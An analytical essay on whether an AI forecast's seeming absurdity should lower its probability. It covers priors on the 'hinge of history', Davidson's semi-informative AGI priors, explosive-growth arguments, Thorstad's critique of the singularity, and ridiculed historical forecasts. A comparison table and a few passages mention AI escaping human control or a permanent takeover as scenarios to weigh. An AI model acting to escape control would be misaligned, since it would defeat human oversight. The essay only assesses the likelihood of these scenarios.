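A forecast can be unfamiliar and still be consistent with the laws of nature. Bensinger (2013), in *Reality is weirdly normal*, applies this point to the argument that an explosion of machine intelligence won't happen because it would be unusual and nothing unusual has ever happened. The claim that nothing unusual has ever happened is true only if "usual" means consistent with the laws of nature, but the claim that an intelligence explosion would be unusual uses the word to mean familiar. Most of what obeys the laws of nature is unfamiliar to us. Bensinger infers that absurdity is a poor guide to probability. This is fair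 for quantum physics, but less so for next year's economy, where familiar things happen most of the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in yet another sense, to mean that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They call this claim so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. A claim that weak is compatible with some very unfamiliar futures. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum understands Narayanan to expect gradual progress, over a few decades, towards systems that can replace people in much of what they do. The contributor argues that if this is right, "normal" is the wrong word.

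It would be easy to conclude that the forecast was absurd all along, but that depends on the date. A rough ranking might look like this:

| Forecast | How far it offends common sense over two years | How far by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as normal technology | Hardly at all | Somewhat, if machines can do most mental work and society has adapted only slowly |
| AI progress stalls | Hardly at all to most people, more to those who follow the trend | Somewhat, given the money and effort going into AI |
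| Explosive growth | Very strongly | Strongly |
| AI escapes human control | Strongly | Strongly, though films have made the idea familiar |

Over two years, there are believable alternatives to the dramatic forecasts, so someone who finds explosive growth by 2028 absurd can shift probability from that forecast to one of them. Forecasts for 2050 differ less in how absurd they seem, so her impressions of absurdity should change her probabilities less.

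### Whose common sense

The ranking also depends on who is judging. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that policy-makers often treat human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the big companies pursue it as a serious goal. Narayanan and Kapoor say that nobody outside Silicon Valley could take them for sceptics. AI strategy leads in other industries told them that their essay matched what they already thought, and economists who study AI and work tend to expect smaller effects than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

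Public language about AI is also changing. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha thinks such words distort how people understand the technology, and Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the word "normal" too. There may no longer be a settled common sense about AI. An engineer who finds slow change absurd and a civil servant who finds fast change absurd have each learned from the people around them what to expect. Neither reaction is worth much as evidence until someone checks how often each group has been right.

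## Turning "too wild" into a starting probability

People who find opposite forecasts absurd can't settle much by comparing their reactions, but they can try to explain them. In 2021 Karnofsky proposed that when people call a forecast "too wild" without finding a flaw in the argument for it, they usually have in mind some simple reason it seems very unlikely. If someone predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years, the listener may think of the hundreds of years in which it hasn't been. He then starts with a low probability and asks what makes the next decade different.

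The reaction has now become a prior, and the prior determines how much evidence the forecaster needs:

likelihood ratio needed = target odds / prior odds

Karnofsky went through the simple views that might make transformative AI seem too wild, and they lead to very different priors.

### The most important century

Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another. He thought transformative AI was about two thirds likely to arrive by 2100. If it did, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events, and if that happened, at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying two thirds by the first 50% gives about 33%, and multiplying that by the second 50% gives about 17%.

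There are many centuries, however, and only one can be the most important. How low a prior this implies depends on how many centuries one counts:

| Assumption | Prior for this century | Ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are 50,000 years old and have as long again to go | 1 in 1,000 | 176 |
| Humans are 5 million years old and have as long again to go | 1 in 100,000 | 17,600 |
| Civilisation lasts for billions of years | Below 1 in 10 million | Above 1.8 million |

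Karnofsky replied that anyone who expects billions of years of civilisation must think that we live near its beginning, when people are more likely to make decisions that shape the rest. If there is a 10% chance that our descendants will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which the launch happens. He conceded that this was only about a hundredth of his own estimate.

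In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) worked out the objection more carefully. He calls people influential if they can do a lot of expected good by spending resources now instead of investing them for later. He asks whether we are among the million most influential people who will ever live, and thinks we should treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live before we look at any evidence. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the prior probability that we are among that million is one in a million trillion. If there are only a hundred trillion, it is one in 100 million, and raising it to 10% would take a likelihood ratio of about ten million. A medical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a ratio of about 3. The case that AI is about to decide the whole future consists of informal arguments,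 and MacAskill doubts that they could be millions of times stronger than that.

He also finds the claim fishy. If someone deals a pack of cards in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it. Likewise, if we conclude that we live at the turning point of history, we should suspect our reasoning. An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), lists other people who might have thought the same, including early Christians and those who lived through the Reformation or the world wars. If people in one century out of a hundred would mistakenly think they saw such evidence, its likelihood ratio is at most 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000.

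MacAskill accepts that our time is unusual, mainly because economic growth this fast can't last. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of fast growth should also think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000 years. Spreading 10% evenly over those 100 centuries gives ours a 1 in 1,000 chance, which is also Karnofsky's figure. But MacAskill expects later people to be more influential, because they will know more. An educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms, would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future directly.

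Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, replied in the comments on the 2019 version that the result depends mostly on the choice of prior. Events that can happen only once, such as extinction or a permanent takeover, are less likely to happen in a later century because they may already have happened. Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in n trials a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next trial. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries without such an event, so the chance for the next century is about 1 in 2,000. If one counts lifetimes instead of centuries, the chance rises to about 5%, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

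MacAskill answered that the rule fails for superlatives. If there will only ever be three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, which add up to only 3/4. Ord agreed that he would not use the rule for a superlative in a population of known size. MacAskill was asking who ranks highest, while Ord was asking when something will first happen, which is closer to what a forecaster of AI wants to know.

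Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill assumes a vast future, although many people think this time is decisive because humanity might soon die out. If N is the number of centuries left, including this one, the prior that ours is the most influential of them is the average of 1/N, not 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that there are a million centuries left, the average of N is about 900,000, which suggests a prior of roughly 1 in 900,000. But the average of 1/N is just over 10%, because this century is certain to be the most influential one left if no others follow. This correction helps someone who fears extinction much more than someone who predicts a galactic civilisation.

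Karnofsky was suspicious of any reasoning that would reliably make people in the most important century conclude that they weren't in it, but a well-calibrated low prior can do this. Suppose people in each of 1,000 centuries see equally impressive evidence that theirs is the most important. People in 999 of those centuries are right to doubt it, and people in the remaining one can do better only if their evidence differs from everyone else's.

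A forecaster can also expect transformative AI by 2100 without believing that this century matters more than all others. In that case, the rarity of important centuries is only weak evidence against her forecast, and she needs a prior for the technology itself.

### Counting years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped to run, tried to set such a prior with as little information about AI as possible. He imagined someone who has been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began, and asked when that person should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. The person has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

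Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/66, and the chance of at least one success in the next 16 years is about 20%. Davidson thought this far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the very first year of research. He therefore let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability p. In the version he favoured, the chance of success after n failures is

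1 / (n + 1/p)

With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. With p = 1/300 and n = 64, the chance for the next year is 1/364. To find the chance over 16 years, we multiply the chances of failure:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of failing every time is 95.8%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

Davidson chose p by thinking about similar cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100. He also tried counting increases in researchers' total working time, or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, as trials instead of years. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would take place in the years ahead. The resulting chances of AGI by 2036 vary widely:

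| What counts as a trial | p low | p central | p high | p high, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' time | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson averaged several of these rules, with weights he set by intuition, and allowed some chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimates of the probability of AGI in 2021 were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

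These priors take far less evidence to overcome than a prior based on the rarity of important centuries. Moving from 13% to the 50% that Karnofsky gave transformative AI by 2060 requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 7, and moving from 20% to his two thirds by 2100 requires a ratio of 8. The comparison is rough, since AI could transform the world without being able to do everything a person can. Still, Davidson's method is a good answer to the objection that researchers have tried for decades and failed. A few decades of failure are weak evidence about the next few, and anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have expected at the outset that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

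A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, called it useless because there is no first trial at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection. He argued that the trials don't have to be real, because the rule amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI requires, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. His defence works, but the forecaster still has to decide how much effort AGI was likely to take, which is the hard part.

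The rule also leaves out everything that AI systems have learned to do. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, then with p = 1/300 its chance of arriving in 2027 is 1 in 370, hardly different from the 1 in 364 for 2021. Davidson intended his numbers as a starting point to be adjusted for such evidence, so a forecaster who uses them unadjusted is missing most of that evidence.

### Two centuries of growth, or a hundred

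The other main source of the "too wild" reaction is the steady economic growth of the last two centuries. Karnofsky thought transformative AI might imply growth of 100% a year or more, and he agreed that such a sharp break from the trend was a reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI before 2036.

Over a longer period, however, growth has sped up a great deal. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that growth first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500, so a naive extrapolation puts the next one, to 30%, within a few decades. The curve Roodman fitted to this history implies explosive growth by 2043–2065. Roodman warned that the model can't fully accommodate anything as sudden as the industrial revolution, and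 that people should read its projection loosely.

Economists have a possible explanation for both records. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person settled at about 2% a year. If AI systems could replace human workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth might accelerate again. Many standard growth models also predict explosive growth once machines can fully substitute for labour.

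Davidson took the objections seriously. Growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record, and no large sector of the economy shows signs of it. A few tasks that machines can't do might hold back the rest, and each advance in technology already takes more research than the last. As populations stop growing, the number of researchers may too, which would slow economic growth. He concluded that explosive growth and stagnation were both plausible. In a summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, he gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing explosive growth this century. He also gave at least a 25% chance to the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100, or growing about 1.4% a year.

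The experts in the best survey he could find were much more doubtful. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. A normal curve with that mean and standard deviation gives an average of 5% or more a chance of about 0.4%, and 30% practically no chance. These probabilities come from the shape of the curve rather than from the experts, because the survey didn't ask about outcomes with less than a 10% chance. The organisers had also shown the experts growth figures only for 1900–2000 and told them nothing about advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. So although the survey is good evidence that experts expected ordinary growth, it is poor evidence of how surprised they would be by anything else.

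### Thorstad's case against the singularity

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the strongest case that believers in dramatic AI progress haven't met the burden of proof in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He criticises the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad is willing to assume that AI can come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence could then keep growing so fast for so long.

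Thorstad, like Modis with his S-curves, warns that explosive growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed. He gives several reasons to expect AI's growth to level off too. Good ideas become harder to find, as in medicine, where a billion dollars of research led to more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks can slow both AI's improvement and its adoption. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasts.

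Thorstad then examines two arguments for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers will build proportionately more intelligent systems, and compares Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when many discoveries were easy, can't show that progress will stay fast. Bostrom's model assumes that chips improved at a steady rate with constant research effort, but maintaining that rate took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971.

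Both criticisms succeed, but when an argument for a claim fails, we should only go back to the probability we would have given the claim without it. Thorstad goes further and thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false. That is justified only if his reasons for expecting a slowdown are strong enough on their own.

If Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find, whether this stops AI from improving itself depends on how much each improvement adds to research. Suppose each doubling of ability makes the next doubling r times as hard and multiplies the available research effort by k. The next doubling then takes r/k times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if k is greater than r. Thorstad's figures for chips give a rough estimate of r. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold.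 That is about 14% more effort per doubling, so r is about 1.14. If each doubling also added more than 14% to the research effort, progress would accelerate even as ideas got harder to find. Better AI might do this by multiplying the number of AI researchers, whereas better chips did not multiply the number of human chip designers. This model leaves out bottlenecks, and the value of k is unknown.

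A true singularity requires still more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the exact condition: the times between improvements must add up to a finite total, while the improvements themselves add up to infinity. If the first doubling takes two years and each one after that takes half as long as the one before, the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If the time per doubling never shrinks, there is no singularity. But ability that doubles every two years still grows a thousandfold in twenty years. The physical limits Thorstad cites rule out infinite intelligence, but they may be too far off to stop AI from transforming the economy first.

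Thorstad's evidence of linear gains is also less clear than it looks. On the usual chess scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. He could fairly answer that the odds of winning at chess don't measure intelligence either.

His argument is most effective against forecasts in which AI goes from human level to overwhelming superiority within months. He says in a footnote that weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. Neither transformative AI nor growth of 30% a year requires a singularity, so someone who accepts everything he says about sustained growth could still expect both.

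### How the reference class drives the result

The economic record shows how much depends on which past cases a forecaster counts. In *The future of growth* (2017), Magnus Vinding points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. In earlier history, three doublings had generally made growth faster. He thinks there is a real chance that the fastest growth is already behind us. The economist Robin Hanson, whom he quotes, counts the rare transitions between one kind of economy and the next, and reaches the opposite conclusion:

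| Cases counted | What they suggest if the pattern continues |
|---|---|
| World growth since 1965 | Growth slows further |
| Income per person in the richest countries over 150 years | About 2% a year until 2100 |
| World output over 10,000 years | Explosive growth by 2043–2065 |
| Past transitions to a faster-growing economy | An economy that doubles every 7–16 days, starting within about 70 years |

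These all describe the same economy, and more data on past growth won't show which description to extend. That depends on what caused the growth and whether the cause will persist. Davidson compromised by relying mainly on the recent record for the near future, because its data are better, and giving the longer record more weight for later dates.

A forecaster who can't decide between reference classes can average their estimates, weighting each by how much she trusts it. Suppose the recent record gives her a 1% chance of explosive growth by 2100 and the long record gives her 60%. If she puts 80% of her weight on the recent record, her prior is about 13%. If she puts 95% on it, her prior is still about 4%. The higher estimate contributes most of the average unless she gives it almost no weight. Similarly, for the hinge of history, someone who is 90% sure that MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 is the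 right prior, and gives the remaining 10% to Ord's 5%, ends up at about 0.5%, which is 500 times MacAskill's figure. To hold a very low prior, a forecaster therefore has to be confident in the reference class as well as in the arithmetic.

### Counting the wildness twice

A forecaster who has already set a low prior because a claim seems wild may still count the wildness a second time. For example, she might accept Davidson's 13% for AGI by 2060, but then cut it because the idea seems absurd. The ratio of 1/19 from the invented example of everyday claims would lower her estimate to 0.8%, and the milder ratio of two thirds for long-range claims would lower it to 9%. She may find the idea absurd because nobody has ever built such a machine, although people have tried since 1956, but the 13% was calculated from that same information.

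The mistake is easy to see in symbols. Let H be the forecast, B the facts that went into the prior, and F her feeling that the forecast is absurd. After B, the only further evidence F can provide is

P(F | H and B) / P(F | not H and B)

If the feeling is just her reaction to B, she would have it whether or not the forecast was right. The ratio is then 1, so her credence should not change. She may lower it only if the feeling reflects something the prior left out. For instance, an engineer who has watched many projects fail may sense a problem he can't yet describe. He should try to work out what it is, and how often such hunches have been right.

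Philosophers can make the same error. Thorstad's first reason for scepticism about the singularity hypothesis is that it is an extraordinary claim, by which he means that it has a low prior. His other reasons include bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If those are why the prior is low, calling the claim extraordinary adds no further reason. The reasons overlap less if the prior is low because such growth has almost never lasted, but they still overlap, since bottlenecks and limits are a large part of why it hasn't lasted.

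MacAskill told Ord that claims about living at the decisive moment seemed extraordinary to him, and that his discussion of priors was "one way of cashing out why". It is fine to choose a prior to match a feeling, but that prior doesn't then confirm the feeling. His suspicion of his own reasoning concerns how easily people come to believe such claims when they are false, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio rather than the prior, and he can count it there once.

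People can also count a forecast's wildness against it again each time new evidence arrives. Suppose a forecast starts at 1%, and three independent findings each favour it by a ratio of 10. Together they raise it to 91%. A sceptic sees that the first finding alone would raise the forecast only to 9%, decides that this is not extraordinary evidence, and goes back to 1%. He does the same with the second and the third. He is right that no single finding makes the forecast likely, but by returning to 1% each time he applies the low prior three times, and no number of such findings could persuade him.

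A forecaster also shouldn't multiply the priors in this section together. The rarity of important centuries, the years of failed research and the record of economic growth are overlapping ways of judging how unusual a future with transformative AI would be. Where the priors concern the same event, she can choose between them or average them. If she starts with the 8% probability of AGI by 2036 from Davidson's method, then multiplies by 1 in 1,000 because important centuries are rare, she gets less than 1 in 10,000. That would be a reasonable estimate only if AGI had to make this century the most important in history, and if AGI's arrival were also no evidence that this century is the most important, but those two conditions contradict each other.

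## Forecasts that were dismissed as absurd, and what happened

Forecasters who give a low prior to anything that sounds absurd are relying on a record of past claims that they have usually never checked. Forecasts about technologies other than AI provide a long record, and for each one we can check whether people widely called it absurd and whether it came true.

### Flying machines

Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, tried to launch a piloted flying machine over the Potomac on October 7, 1903, and it dropped into the river. Two days later the New York Times called this a "ridiculous fiasco" in an editorial that IFLScience quotes. The Times reasoned that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve into a good flier, and a bird with none might need ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a real flying machine in one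 million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial, so even the lower estimate was about five million times too long.

The editorial writer was wrong about pace, because evolution works through chance variations over many generations, whereas an engineer can test a wing and change it the same day. But the Times was right about Langley's machine, which did not fly until the aviator Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and then only barely, according to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*. In December 1903 the newspaper advised Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts. This was reasonable advice for Langley, but his failures were little evidence of whether anyone else could succeed.

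The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a more serious argument. He called the heavier-than-air flying machine a mechanical absurdity, according to Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, and thought that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" would let people fly long distances. Part of his case concerned size. If a designer doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight increases eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. That is true, but the lift of a wing also depends on speed:

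lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle

The larger machine can therefore carry its weight by flying about 1.4 times as fast. It then needs about 11 times the power from an engine that can be only eight times as heavy, so the real obstacle was engine weight. Newcomb was right about how weight grows with size but misjudged the engineering. The Wrights had first run their light petrol engine in February 1903, eight months before he published an article against flight in the Independent.

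Many Americans trusted Newcomb even after the Wrights had flown. Acquaintances of the brothers avoided mentioning the reported flight because they found the subject embarrassingly preposterous, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*. So people can reject news of an event, as well as a forecast of it, because it seems absurd.

Still, not everyone thought flight was absurd. One of Langley's unpiloted steam models flew more than half a mile in 1896, and the US Army then paid him $50,000 to build a larger machine. But Wilbur Wright later admitted that in 1901 he had told his brother people would not fly for fifty years.

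### Rockets, atoms and the radio telephone

On January 13, 1920, the New York Times mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for proposing that a rocket could reach the Moon. The Times claimed that a rocket could not work in a vacuum because it would have nothing to push against, and wrote that Goddard seemed to lack knowledge taught in high schools. The claim was wrong because the gas a rocket expels pushes it forward whether or not there is air outside. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a near-vacuum and measured their thrust. The Times published a correction on July 17, 1969, the day after Apollo 11 left for the Moon.

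Critics could have made a better objection from engineering. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out in 1903 how fast a rocket can go:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. If its exhaust leaves at 2.4 kilometres a second, roughly the best that Goddard had measured, its starting mass must be about 106 times its final mass, even before allowing for gravity and air resistance. An engineer in 1920 could reasonably have doubted that anyone would build such a rocket soon.

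Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, knew far more about atoms than the Times did about rockets. In a speech in Leicester on September 11, 1933, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He reasoned that experimenters had to fire enormous numbers of particles to hit a few nuclei, so they put in far more energy than they got out.

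The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and looked for a way around the obstacle it described. He realised that if some element absorbed one neutron and released two, the process could sustain itself. The number of neutrons would double at each step, and after 80 steps it would exceed 10^24, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction on December 2, 1942.

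Rutherford was right about the experiments he described but wrong to assume that nobody would find a better process. Enrico Fermi, who led the Chicago team, also doubted that a chain reaction was likely. In 1939 he called it a remote possibility and, when a colleague asked what he meant, said 10%. Someone who starts at 10% can be persuaded by moderate evidence that someone who dismisses the idea as moonshine may not look for.

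In 1913, prosecutors charged Lee de Forest with fraud for promising that radio would soon carry speech across the Atlantic. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* quotes the charge, which called his statements "absurd and deliberately misleading" without giving a technical reason. In 1915, AT&T engineers sent speech from Virginia to Paris, using hundreds of vacuum tubes descended from one that de Forest had invented. The prosecutors were wrong about whether it could be done and how soon, but their suspicion of fraud had some basis. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted two of his business associates, so investors could lose money on a share offer even though the technology behind it worked.

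### Perpetual motion, cold fusion and the end of the world

Other ridiculed forecasts failed. Inventors have promised perpetual-motion machines for centuries, and none has ever worked. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine them, arguing that friction would use up any machine's motion and noting that the search had ruined families. The academy could not cite the conservation of energy, which was not established until the 1840s, but physicists later confirmed that its decision was right.

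The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons were received more warmly when they announced, on March 23, 1989, that a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode had produced more heat than chemistry could explain, and that the source was nuclear fusion. Many scientists rushed to repeat the experiment, and the state of Utah set aside $5 million for research. Physicists objected that known fusion reactions between heavy-hydrogen nuclei release about 3.65 million electronvolts on average, and that about half of them emit a neutron. One watt of heat would therefore require about 1.7 trillion reactions and release nearly a trillion neutrons every second, enough to endanger anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons had reported only tens of thousands a second. Several major laboratories found no fusion, and in November 1989 a US government panel concluded that there was no convincing evidence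 for it.

People now mention cold fusion alongside perpetual motion, but its critics won the argument with a calculation and failed replications, not by calling it absurd. Someone who dismissed it as absurd on the first day would have been right, but the same reasoning would have led them to dismiss Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction, which proved correct.

Dated predictions of the world's end have an even worse record. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844, because they read 2,300 days in the Book of Daniel as years and counted from 457 BC. The broadcaster Harold Camping announced the Day of Judgement for May 21, 2011, and then moved the end of the world to October. Nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction, so the list of failures is weaker evidence than a similar list for perpetual motion. The better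 reason to dismiss Miller and Camping is that their methods had no connection with anything that could end the world.

### What conservation of energy ruled out

Yudkowsky observed that no surprise of the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy. A forecaster in 1850, for example, could have used that law to correctly reject every perpetual motion machine, however persuasive its inventor.

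Nuclear power is a harder case because, as a commenter on *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* objected, conservation of energy holds for it only if mass counts as energy. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about as much heat as burning 2,700 tonnes of coal and reduces the total mass by about a gram. A physicist of 1850 who knew nothing of this energy source might have mistaken a reactor for a perpetual-motion machine.

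In 1903, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour, with no sign of running down. A few physicists wondered whether energy was conserved. Most looked for a hidden source, and Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy located it inside the atom.

Both Yudkowsky and the commenter have a point. The law held, in the sense that nobody has ever got energy from nothing. But to use it against a particular machine, a critic had to know every possible source of the machine's energy. The Academy could safely reject perpetual motion because inventors claimed their machines needed no source of energy, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel.

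### Forecasts that people accepted

Forecasts that sound sensible can fail too. In 1955 David Sarnoff, head of the electronics company RCA, wrote that people could take it for granted that atomic fuel would power ships, aircraft, locomotives and even cars before 1980. That year a vacuum cleaner manufacturer predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners within about ten years. Nuclear ships did arrive, but small reactors for cars and homes would have needed heavy shielding and been very dangerous in an accident. These forecasters knew that the physics worked but badly misjudged the engineering and the cost.

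Public opinion about atomic energy reversed in just over twenty years. In 1933 the leading expert called it moonshine, and in 1955 a business leader took atomic cars for granted. Today an atomic vacuum cleaner sounds absurd again. Physicists learned a great deal between 1933 and 1955, but the basic physics of fission has hardly changed since then.

The Apollo missions also raised expectations about space. Between 1968 and 1971, more than 93,000 people joined the airline Pan Am's waiting list for flights to the Moon. In 1981, the physicist Gerard O'Neill predicted that there would be many space colonies by about 2010. There were none by 2010, mainly because launching people and materials remained expensive.

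Duller forecasts have failed in the same way. In 1901 Thomas Edison told an interviewer that builders would one day choose from a few dozen standard moulds and "pour" a house in cement, as Scientific American reported. In 1920 an Ohio newspaper wrote that many scientific men expected coal and gas to fall out of common use within a century. Weird Universe's *Predictions for 2020 from 1920* (2020) notes that both still dominated in 2020. Neither forecast has become a famous mistake, perhaps because neither is very funny.

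### Choosing the cases

The cases of the Wrights, Goddard and Szilard show that a forecast can sound absurd to intelligent people and still come true. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because lists of famous mistakes leave out nearly all the correct dismissals.

Dismissals of technologies that worked are also easy to find, because almost every important invention had at least one critic in print. A single hostile editorial can make it seem as if everyone thought the idea absurd. Most correct dismissals are forgotten, because nobody looks up editorials about machines that failed.

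In 2007, shortly before writing about the absurdity heuristic, Yudkowsky invented a test that doesn't rely on famous critics but has its own selection problem. He asked readers to imagine living in 1901 and choosing between two sets of strange statements. In the first, painting yourself a certain colour reverses gravity, billions of black spheres fill the sky and lower prostitutes on bungee cords, and your grandchildren think it evil to jail thieves instead of spanking them. In the second, nothing can exceed a certain speed and lengths and times change as you approach it, a worldwide network of adding machines transmits pornography as numbers, and your grandchildren think it evil to reject a presidential candidate for being black. The second set is broadly true, but someone in 1901 might have found both equally absurd.

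One commenter replied that this was hindsight bias, since most things that would have sounded silly in 1901 really were silly. The commenter was right that most were. Yudkowsky's test can't show what share of ridiculous-sounding statements are true, because he picked true ones and invented false ones to match. His wording also made the true ones sound stranger, as when he comically described computers as "adding machines". A plainer account of the internet might have seemed merely ambitious.

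Other commenters pointed out that physicists had partly anticipated relativity. George FitzGerald had proposed in 1889 that moving objects contract, and by 1899 Hendrik Lorentz had equations in which time slowed as well. Yudkowsky agreed that at least some specialists often foresee the most absurd-sounding events. He concluded that one has to study the technical details to judge whether something is possible, and that surface absurdity is no evidence at all. Studying the details is good advice, as Szilard's example shows, but it doesn't follow that absurdity should be ignored, since a weak clue is still useful to a person who can't study the details.

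Most of the arguments Muehlhauser (2019) had seen about the feasibility of long-range forecasting in general were also purely anecdotal. He wrote this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, an essay published by Open Philanthropy that reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead. A better approach is to take a whole list of forecasts and score every one.

### Lists from 1900 and 1967

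In December 1900 the journalist John Elfreth Watkins published predictions for the next hundred years in the Ladies' Home Journal, after consulting leading scientists and scholars. He warned that his predictions would seem "strange, almost impossible". He expected people to send colour photographs over any distance, buy ready-cooked meals, and talk by wireless telephone from the middle of the Atlantic to Chicago. The wireless telephone prediction resembles the promise that led prosecutors to charge de Forest 13 years later. Watkins also expected people to exterminate mosquitoes, drop the letters C, X and Q from the alphabet, and grow strawberries as large as apples.

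His list includes the misses, so it is a fairer sample than a collection of famous mistakes. But journalists revive it because of its successes, and an equally confident list with fewer hits might have been forgotten. It is also hard to score because its predictions vary in importance. Americans have grown taller, as he predicted, but that can't count as much as predicting the global telephone network.

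The professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener produced a better test in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright later had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 ("a truly remarkable prediction") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

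Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these forecasts. If this means that they expected about 92.5% to come true, their average log score was

0.45 × ln 0.925 + 0.55 × ln 0.075 = −1.46

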